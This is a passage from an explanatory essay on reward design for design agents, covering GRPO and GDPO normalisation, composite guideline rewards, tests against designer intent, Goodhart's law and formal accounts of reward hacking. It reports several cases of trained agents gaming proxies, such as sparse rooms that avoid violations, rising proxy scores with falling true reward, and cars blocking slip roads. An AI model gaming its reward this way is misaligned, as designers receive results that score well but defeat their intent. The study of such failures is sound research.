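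Other results are more modest. Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training an image generator on either faithfulness to the prompt or visual preference alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both.

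Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found little difference between GDPO and GRPO on programming tasks with seven rewards. Average pass rates differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for the three smallest of four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. Hu and colleagues were promoting a third method, but that gave them no obvious reason to favour GRPO over GDPO.

The tool-calling experiment also shows that the division in GRPO's formula affects what the model learns, not only the size of the updates. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format, and correct formatting was 0%. This is probably because, in groups where every answer is equally correct, only the format reward differs, and the division scales that small difference up to the usual size. Without the division, the format reward has little effect even when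 it is the only term that varies.

### What normalisation cannot restore

If a term has the same value throughout the group, its standard deviation is zero and there is nothing to rescale. Implementations usually set its contribution to zero, so separate normalisation gives a constant term no more influence than GRPO does.

A term that is almost constant causes the opposite problem. Take a group of 16 answers, of which 8 are correct and 15 have the right format, and compare two of them:

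| Answer | Correctness advantage | Format advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong format | 1.00 | −3.87 | −2.87 |
| Incorrect, right format | −1.00 | 0.26 | −0.74 |

With equal weights, GRPO gives these answers the same advantage. Separate normalisation gives the correct one a far lower advantage, because its formatting mistake is the only one in the group. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, give a similar example and reduce a term's weight as its average approaches the stated maximum. They acknowledge that the distance to that maximum may not be room for improvement. For example, OID-PPO's pathway score would always seem to have plenty of room, because it can't exceed 0.26.

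Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is higher when a task's rewards vary little within the group. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a small bonus for predicting the next observation produced advantages of 5 to 9 standard deviations. Making the bonus smaller would not have helped, because the division cancelled its coefficient. Under separate normalisation, too, weights have an effect only if the developer applies them after the division.

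Separate normalisation doesn't always resolve profile aliasing either. Liu and colleagues discuss a group of three outputs that score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on another. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero and the group provides no learning signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives the same result, although Liu and colleagues say it would provide a signal. Each output's score on the second term is 1 minus its score on the first, so its standardised scores on the two terms are exact negatives and cancel.

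The most important limit is that a term's spread does not measure how much the designer cares about it. Ichihara and colleagues accept that equal weights after normalisation may be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style. Setting different weights may not be enough. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, and with both GRPO and GDPO the model soon satisfied the limit almost perfectly. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. A possible explanation is that most groups contained only answers of acceptable length, so the weight multiplied a difference of zero.

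Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness, after four training runs with variants of GDPO failed to beat a system that did so. According to its run logs, a diluted signal caused only two of the failures, conflict between the rewards made one run unstable, and another run ran out of memory partly because of its implementation. The four runs are therefore weak evidence against GDPO.

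### Removing and reweighting terms in graphic design

The three equally weighted groups of metrics in Deganutti and colleagues' reward cover perceptual quality, rendering fidelity (text and colour) and spatial accuracy (the number of components). To see what each group contributes, they retrained the system without it and scored the results on the full composite:

| Metrics in the training reward | Composite score |
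|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.530 |
| Without spatial accuracy | 0.523 |
| Without perceptual quality | 0.498 |
| Without rendering fidelity | 0.491 |

They conclude that all three groups contribute. The differences look smaller when compared with the total improvement from the untrained system's score of 0.398. Training without the spatial metrics still achieved about 95% of that improvement, even though those metrics carry a third of the nominal weight. Perhaps prompts that improve the text and colours also tend to produce the right number of components, or perhaps the spatial metrics had little influence on training. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because it has no separate scores for each metric. The gap of 0.007 could also easily be chance, since it comes from a single run on 50 training examples.

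Removing a group of metrics is also almost certain to lower the composite, because the agent stops training on something the test still measures. A comparison by human judges would be better evidence that the missing metrics matter to designers.

In the reweighting experiment described earlier, most of the favoured metrics got worse despite having about 90% of the weight. Deganutti and colleagues explain this by saying that GRPO already rescales each metric by its variance, but their formula standardises only the total, as ordinary GRPO does. GDPO and MO-GRPO do rescale each metric, but even there the weights still have an effect if the developer applies them after the rescaling.

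A better explanation may be that the favoured metrics already dominated the composite. Deganutti and colleagues describe them as more variable than the others. If the four favoured metrics each had a standard deviation of 0.2 within a group, the five perceptual metrics each had 0.05, and all nine were independent, the favoured four would account for 99% of the composite's variance under the default weights. Giving them more weight could hardly increase their combined influence, so the changes in the results would mostly reflect the new balance among those four and chance variation in a single run. Logging each metric's standard deviation within the training groups would show whether the four did dominate.

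## Designer intent and how to test a reward against it

A reward can misstate what the designer wants even when every term affects training. A formula may measure its guideline incorrectly, which violates premise 1, or the list of guidelines may leave out something the designer cares about, which violates premise 5. To check for either fault, a developer first has to decide what counts as the designer's intent.

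### Three readings of intent

A designer's intent could be a ranking of finished designs, a standard that every acceptable design must meet, or something the designer works out only by seeing results.

If the designer's intent is a ranking, the averaged reward is wrong whenever it reverses part of that ranking, as it does for the bed that cuts off the armchair. Reversals near the top matter most because the agent learns to produce whatever scores highest.

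If the designer's intent is a minimum standard for every guideline, the average can rank an unacceptable room above an acceptable one. Suppose a designer accepts a room if it scores at least 0.5 on all six guidelines and rejects it otherwise. A room that scores 0.5 on every guideline is acceptable and averages 0.5, while a room with five scores of 1 and one of 0 is unacceptable but averages 0.83. Any cut-off on the average that admits the acceptable room also admits the unacceptable one.

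If designers work out what they want by seeing results, weights fixed in advance can't reflect what they learn. A client may ask for an open living room, then see one and realise there is nowhere to put the toys. A single room delivered by an agent also gives the client less to learn from than Merrell and colleagues' list of suggestions does.

In this last case, the initial weights can't contradict the designer's preference, because the designer hasn't formed one yet. But the designer can still reject the finished room, and the reward is supposed to predict that later judgement. People also seem to bring some intent to a design task and to keep it when a score favours a different design.

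In *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) asked 353 people to design chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique. Participants completed one round without feedback, then another round in which a score from 0 to 100 changed with every edit. For half of them, the score measured how closely the chair resembled chairs other people had designed for the same goal. For the other half, it measured resemblance to a random target.

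Participants raised their average score by 19.1 points when the score matched the goal and by 9.6 when it was unrelated. Those shown the unrelated score made chairs that scored higher on the goal-related score, which was hidden from them, than on the one they saw. Nath and colleagues conclude that people used the scores to serve their intent and did not let the scores shape it. The comparison is not conclusive, because a random target may be harder to match and the unrelated score did have some effect. An agent that learns only from the reward cannot discount a bad score as a person can, because it has no other standard.

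### What a guideline loses when it becomes a formula

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space*, describe LayoutDSL, a language model that furnishes rooms by writing placement instructions. They first trained it on existing layouts and then used GRPO with five rewards between 0 and 1:

- **Collision** is 1 minus the largest overlap between two pieces of furniture, ignoring overlaps below a threshold.
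- **Out of bounds** is 1 if every piece has at most 1% of its area outside the room, and 0 otherwise.
- **Forbidden placement** is 1 if the space in front of every door is clear and no tall cabinet stands in front of a window, again with a 1% tolerance. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Reachability** is the average share of clear floor on the side from which people use each piece. It drops to 0 unless at least 99% of the free floor forms one connected area.
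- **Logicality** is 1 if the main furniture suits the type of room and the layout follows a rule for that type, such as not letting the bed's orientation conflict with the door. Otherwise it is 0.

These formulas are clear and easy to compute, but each leaves out part of what a designer would understand by the guideline.

**Thresholds.** A cabinet with 2% of its area in the door zone scores 0, the same as one squarely in the doorway. Under Premise 1, the less obstructive layout must score higher. OID-PPO's accessibility term has the opposite problem because it has no threshold. Covering another 10% of an access area always reduces the reward by the same amount, although one such loss may be harmless and the next may stop a drawer from opening.

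**Exceptions.** Lu and colleagues exempt some pairs of objects from the collision test, but the door rule, as printed, applies to every item. The system's 29 furniture categories include carpets, so a doormat would break the door rule.

The rooms in the training data average about 14 square metres. If half the floor is free, the reachability term allows only 0.07 square metres of disconnected floor. A 5-centimetre gap behind a 1.8-metre sofa, closed at both ends by side tables, has an area of 0.09 square metres. Under the printed formula, a room with this gap scores 0 for reachability, the same as a room that a wardrobe cuts in half.

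Many guidelines describe a usual way of getting a good result rather than the result itself. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In 13 of them, the reward encouraged habits that tend to accompany good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Similarly, "put furniture against the wall" is a usual way to leave usable floor, but a formula that rewards it gives no credit to a layout that leaves plenty of floor in another way.

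The chair experiment has an even clearer term error. The score for "unique" chairs rewarded resemblance to chairs that other people had made for that goal, so it favoured typical designs. Participants rated this score no more useful than the random score.

### A missing term in LayoutDSL

None of the five rewards, as described so far, encourages the agent to furnish the room fully. A bedroom with only a well-placed bed has no collisions, blocked doors or unreachable furniture, so its rewards would average a perfect 1. Knox and colleagues point out that leaving an attribute out of a reward amounts to being indifferent to it. The agent can then sacrifice that attribute for any small gain elsewhere.

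Lu and colleagues anticipated this and multiplied the collision and reachability rewards by

min(number of items / 7, 1)

They train on the equally weighted average of the five rewards, and an answer that the software can't decode scores 0. The lone bed now earns 1/7 for collision and for reachability, which lowers its average to 0.66. They tested three versions of the model on 60 real rooms:

| Training | Collision | Out of bounds | Forbidden placement | Reachability | Logicality | Mean |
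|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing layouts only | 0.715 | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.576 | 0.750 | 0.685 |
| With GRPO, no multiplier | 0.778 | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.737 | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| With GRPO and multiplier | 0.967 | 0.867 | 0.733 | 0.958 | 0.867 | 0.878 |

They conclude that without the multiplier the model tends to avoid violations by placing fewer objects. This is plausible, but they do not report how many objects each version placed. The test metrics are defined like the training rewards, so the multiplier also lowers the test scores of sparse rooms. On the three metrics that do not include the multiplier, the version trained without it did better.

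The multiplier also only roughly captures what a designer means by a well-furnished room. It sets the same target of seven items for a small study and a large living room. If five pieces are right for the study, adding two unnecessary stools that obstruct nothing raises the average by 0.11. The furniture categories include wall pictures and ceiling lamps, so if the count covers them, the agent can reach seven without putting anything more on the floor.

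Because the multiplier affects only two of the five terms, the agent can also make up for breaking another guideline by filling the room. A room with three well-placed pieces averages 0.77, but a room with seven pieces, one of them in front of the door, can average 0.80.

Gemini 3.1, the best of the other systems in the comparison, had a mean of 0.614, less than the lone bed's 0.66. Like OID-PPO's results, these figures measure how well each system satisfies the reward, not which rooms people would prefer.

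### How people write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then observed 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, designing a reward.

Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

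When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the intended behaviour optimal. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant gave the best state the highest number and the worst state the lowest. But the optimal policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, because an agent can earn 0.3 at every step by staying at the water and drinking, while on the way to the food it may become thirsty and lose 1 per step.

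Like this participant, 83% judged each state on its own, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the invalid rewards. A developer could easily make a similar mistake with guidelines by checking that each formula looks reasonable without working out which design maximises their average.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier grids. Of these, 15 (68%) had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by the performance of the agents trained on them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07.

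The study covers one simple game, and professional developers usually have more than an hour. But the results suggest that adjusting weights until the rooms look right is risky, because the new weights may only compensate for a weakness in the current optimiser and may stop working when the developer replaces it.

### Checks before training

A developer can find many faults without training an agent. The simplest check is to tabulate each term's attainable range:

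1. Work out the highest and lowest values the formula can produce.
2. Score a varied set of designs, including excellent ones, terrible ones and odd ones such as a nearly empty room.
3. Look for excellent designs with low scores, bad designs with high scores, and terms that hardly vary.

OID-PPO's pathway term would fail this check on rooms with clear paths, and LayoutDSL's original five terms would fail it on the lone bed.

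The next check is to compare the composite with human choices. The developer shows designers pairs of finished designs without their scores, asks which they prefer, and counts how often the composite scores the preferred design higher.

Knox and colleagues tested published rewards on two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. One car stays parked, and another drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate returns, seven gave the crash a higher return.

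Designers can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash. On a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while staying parked earns 0. If the penalty is raised to 2,000, crashing halfway earns less than staying parked, but a car that crashed once every 3 kilometres would still earn more than a parked one.

Knox and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each of nine rewards, how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. None of the nine required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game. For a room, the equivalent question is how much improvement elsewhere would make up for a blocked door.

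Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite order. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Four designs with no ties make six pairs, so reversing one pair gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

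The designs should be as varied as possible, since similar ones may not reveal the fault. In the paper's test game, coefficients based on 12 varied examples correlated highly with those based on 1,200. Eleven practitioners chose the better of two rewards 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for a spacecraft-landing game. Equal weights don't work well here because the terms need weights of very different sizes. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% if they had not. With only six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

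A composite can also have a high coefficient despite a serious fault, because the coefficient counts every pair equally. Suppose a composite ranks 12 rooms exactly as the designer does, except that it puts the designer's worst room first. It reverses 11 of the 66 pairs, so the coefficient is (55 − 11)/66, which is again 0.67. An agent trained on that composite would learn to produce the worst room. A developer should also check whether any unacceptable design outscores an acceptable one.

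### Checks during and after training

Once training starts, the developer should log every term separately, because the mean can rise substantially while one term barely improves. In LayoutDSL, GRPO training raised the mean from 0.685 to 0.878, but forbidden placement rose only from 0.716 to 0.733. Each room scores 0 or 1 on that term, so the number of test rooms with furniture in a forbidden place fell only from 17 to 16 out of 60.

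For agents that make a series of decisions, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, go further. Many algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action and then following the current policy. When the reward is a weighted sum, its Q-function is one too:

Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₖQₖ

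The algorithm can learn a separate estimate for each term of the reward. To measure a term's influence on a decision, MacGlashan and colleagues compare how training would adjust the action with and without that term. When a term has little influence, the separate estimates help show whether this is because other terms outweigh it or because it hardly varies.

In one example, a simulated two-legged robot learning to cross obstacles often stood still early in training. The penalty for falling dominated its decisions, and its expected reward for moving forward was close to zero. The researchers lowered the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made more progress early on.

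These estimates describe only the current policy, so the developer can't use them to predict what an agent would do after retraining with different weights. For a system that produces a whole design at once, the developer can simply record each term's score and its spread within each training group.

Retraining without one term at a time shows what each contributes, if the developer looks at the designs as well as the scores. But this test can understate the importance of terms that overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs. Removing either might change little, because the other still discourages damage to the car, and a developer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The test also can't reveal an omitted concern, since there is no term to remove. A better way to find one is to show designers the highest-scoring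 designs and ask what is wrong with them.

Finally, someone has to judge the results by a standard other than the training reward. In the package-pushing task described earlier, Lee and colleagues' robot delivered the package every time but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction, because it leaned its torso against the package instead of pushing with its hands. After they had a model revise the reward in response to videos of the robot, the score rose to 0.68. A related vision-language model gave both scores, so ratings from people would be stronger evidence.

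The ratings used to test the reward also have to be separate from those used to tune it. If a developer keeps adjusting the weights to raise designers' ratings of the same ten rooms, those ratings become another training target. The developer can avoid this by setting some rooms aside for a final test.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even careful testing covers only some of the situations an agent will meet. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward, not as a complete statement of it. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each candidate for the true reward is:

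P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true, training environment) × P(true)

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) summarises the key assumption that designers tend to choose a written reward that leads to good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the environment they had in mind. The written reward may be a poor guide in other environments.

Suppose a developer averages clear paths and balance, and tests the result in roomy bedrooms where one layout is best on both. The designer's true weights might be equal, or they might be 0.8 for paths and 0.2 for balance. Either way, the equal-weight reward would have produced the right bedroom, so it is no evidence for one possibility over the other. The difference matters in a cramped room:

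| Layout | Paths | Balance | Value with equal weights | Value with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best balance | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Best paths | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.54 |

An agent that took the written average literally would choose the layout with the best balance. A cautious agent that considered both possibilities could choose the compromise, which has the highest value in the worst case, or ask the designer. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in the original experiments.

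In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. They then combine these rewards as evidence about a single true reward, and more evidence narrows the range of rewards the designer could have meant. A developer could choose one set of weights for a large bedroom and another for a narrow living room, without having to find weights that work in both.

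Booth and colleagues think their results support this approach because many participants wrote rewards that worked in the easier grids and failed in the harder ones. But the key assumption doesn't always hold, since 5 of the 30 rewards failed even in the easier grids. The assumption is also doubtful for equal weights, because a developer may have chosen them by default without looking at any results, which would make them weak evidence of what the developer wants.

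Inverse reward design can help with a concern the reward omits if the software measures it. For example, the agent could treat the distance between armchairs as possibly important and avoid extreme values. If none of the candidate rewards includes that distance, the agent has no reason to be cautious about it.

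## The composite as a proxy: Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Premise 6 is that the composite reward still matches the designer's intent on the designs that training eventually finds. The usual reason to doubt this is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The familiar wording about measures and targets is a later paraphrase.

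### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It discusses a single proxy for a single goal and notes in a footnote that several metrics behave similarly.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for error. Deganutti and colleagues' graphic-design reward includes an aesthetic model's rating, so the posters with the best averages will include some that the model happened to overrate. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a poster that scores x above the mean is better than the mean poster by an expected

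x × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With standard deviations of 0.1 for quality and 0.05 for error, a poster that scores 0.2 above the mean is on average 0.16 above the mean in quality. Choosing higher scores still gives better posters, but the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, quality and score are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Bounding each partial reward helps because it limits the error in each term.

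Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches designs so unusual that the usual relationship between the reward and what the designer wants no longer holds. A dashboard of ordinary size may well be more useful with more insights, but DashBot's insight points are uncapped, so they would keep rising even after the dashboard became too crowded to read. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

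Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Slides with plenty of whitespace may tend to be good because a careful editor has cut them to the essentials, but an agent can get the same whitespace by deleting the argument. Guidelines that describe means to an end are especially vulnerable. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal makes an agent stay there and never pursue the final one. That agent collects rewards indefinitely, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a room that earns one score at the end.

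Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Suppose an agent chooses furniture from a catalogue, and a manufacturer learns that pieces with small access areas raise the average. The manufacturer could understate the access areas of its wardrobes.

These variants fit the individual terms of a composite better than they fit the averaging. The regressional model describes a wrong weight poorly, because the weight favours the same guideline every time and so isn't noise. The adversarial model also fits poorly when the only agent was trained from scratch on the composite, because that agent has no separate goal to pursue. Extremal Goodhart comes closest, and a geometric example below helps explain why.

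### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is possible at all for a higher proxy reward to go with a worse result. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are unhackable if there is no pair of policies in which one policy has a higher expected return, J, than the other under the first reward but a lower one under the second. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

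Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The conclusion still holds if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

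The idea of the proof is easiest to see for an agent that delivers a whole design at once. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Scale each reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. A policy that follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4 gets 0.6 on both scales. A policy that got 0.7 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second would beat this mixture under the first and lose to it under the second, which would make the pair hackable. To avoid such reversals, every policy must get the same number on both scales, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

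Suppose one reward is the plain average and the other is a true objective that weights the same terms differently. Layouts A and B from the first section show that such a pair can be hackable, since B has the higher average but a designer who gives clear paths a weight of 0.7 prefers A. By the theorem, any difference in the weights makes the pair hackable over all policies, unless an exact linear relationship between the terms' expected scores makes the difference irrelevant (for instance, if two terms always move together or one never changes).

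The result is less severe for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, it is hackable, because cleaning the first two rooms earns more proxy points than cleaning the third alone but is worth only 2.5.

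The same reasoning gives a simple limit for guidelines that a design either meets or fails. Suppose there are at least three, every combination is feasible, and one guideline is worth w times as much as each of the others. The average prefers a design that meets m + 1 ordinary guidelines to one that meets m guidelines including the important one. The designer agrees, or is indifferent, as long as

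m + 1 ≥ (m − 1) + w

which holds when w is at most 2. Equal weights are therefore safe in this setting even if one guideline matters up to twice as much as the rest.

Graded scores remove that margin. With true weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the average accepts a loss of 0.1 in clear paths for a gain of 0.102 in balance, a trade the designer would refuse. The designer loses only about 0.001 by it, so a reward can be hackable and still do little harm. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold. They also stress that an agent may never find the damaging policy, even when the pair is hackable.

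### When a concern has no term

Omitting a guideline from the reward can do more damage than weighting one slightly wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but improving one uses up resources that the others need.

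They first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could raise its reward by reducing an omitted attribute a little further to increase a listed one.

Suppose a living room has 12 square metres of free floor, which an agent divides between paths, space around the furniture and a place for children to play. A use that gets x square metres scores √(x/12), so each extra metre is worth less than the last. The designer values the average of all three scores, but the developer forgot to include a term for play:

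| Paths (m²) | Around furniture (m²) | Play (m²) | Average of the two listed terms | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.566 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.548 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.471 |

At first the omission does no harm. In the first row, an extra square metre is worth twice as much for paths as for play, so the designer would also want to move floor from play to paths. In the second row the two are worth the same. After that, every gain in the reward makes the room worse for the designer, and by the end it is worse than it was at the start.

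The last two rows also show why the minimum matters. If a separate rule had reserved 1 square metre for play, the agent would have stopped at 0.548, still slightly above the starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem includes a condition of this kind. Optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if two things hold:

- The feasible states that give the person at least a certain utility form a closed and bounded set, whatever that utility is. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
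- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns, rising costs or both can produce the first condition. The second condition limits what the theorem implies for guideline scores. If the designer's value is an average of three scores between 0 and 1, a drop to 0 in one score lowers that value by at most 1/3. The loss is larger if the designer would reject a room with nowhere to play.

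The model also assumes that the reward keeps rising with every listed attribute. If the reward for those attributes has a ceiling instead, it can protect something the developer forgot. For example, if the paths and the space around the furniture each reached full marks at 4 square metres, the agent would gain nothing by taking the last 4 square metres from play, though it would have no incentive to leave them free either.

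The theorem also does not apply to an omitted concern that improves along with the listed ones, an exception that premise 5 allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for other omitted concerns. The robot can try to leave unlisted attributes as they were, or the person can revise the proxy as the state changes. In the example, a developer who looked at the room in the second row could add a play term before the value fell.

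### Why true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then optimised a text generator against the smaller models. The large model's score for the generator's text rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

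When they chose the best of n answers, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice has moved the output from the original generator's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at α/2β. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional error with normal noise would only have slowed the rise.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found the same shape outside language models and explained it geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a convex solid with flat faces. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space.

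Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. While the policy is inside the solid, the true reward rises too, provided this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

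Reward profiles give a simplified picture of the same process. Suppose a cramped room allows any scores between 0 and 1 for which

clear paths + ½ × balance ≤ 0.9

The agent trains on the plain average, while the designer's weights are 0.8 for paths and 0.2 for balance:

| Stage of training | Clear paths | Balance | Average | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
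| Reaches the limit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| End | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.52 |

Until the agent reaches the limit, it can improve both scores at once, so the room gets better even with the wrong weights. Along the limit, each gain of 0.2 in balance lowers the score for clear paths by 0.1. That exchange raises the average, but the designer doesn't favour it. If the designer's weights had been closer to equal, at 0.6 and 0.4, the designer would have favoured it too, and the value would have risen to 0.64.

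Karwowski and colleagues tested their account on small artificial environments such as grids and trees, using proxies that blended the true reward with another random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often design agents would have the problem.

The same paper also derives a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement becomes too small to guarantee a true improvement. In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every such fall in the true reward, but on average between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost, depending on the environment. The example shows how this loss arises. Stopping at the limit is right for the designer with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the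 designer with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would get a better room if training continued.

### Agreement on ordinary designs

Skalse and colleagues' definition counts almost every imperfect reward as hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition based on how developers choose rewards. A developer usually has some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and picks a measure that works within it. Laidlaw and colleagues represent that range by a base policy, and require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

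One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence everyone else. Among ordinary drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But when an agent maximises average speed, its cars block the slip roads. Traffic already on the motorway flows freely, while the drivers behind those cars never get on.

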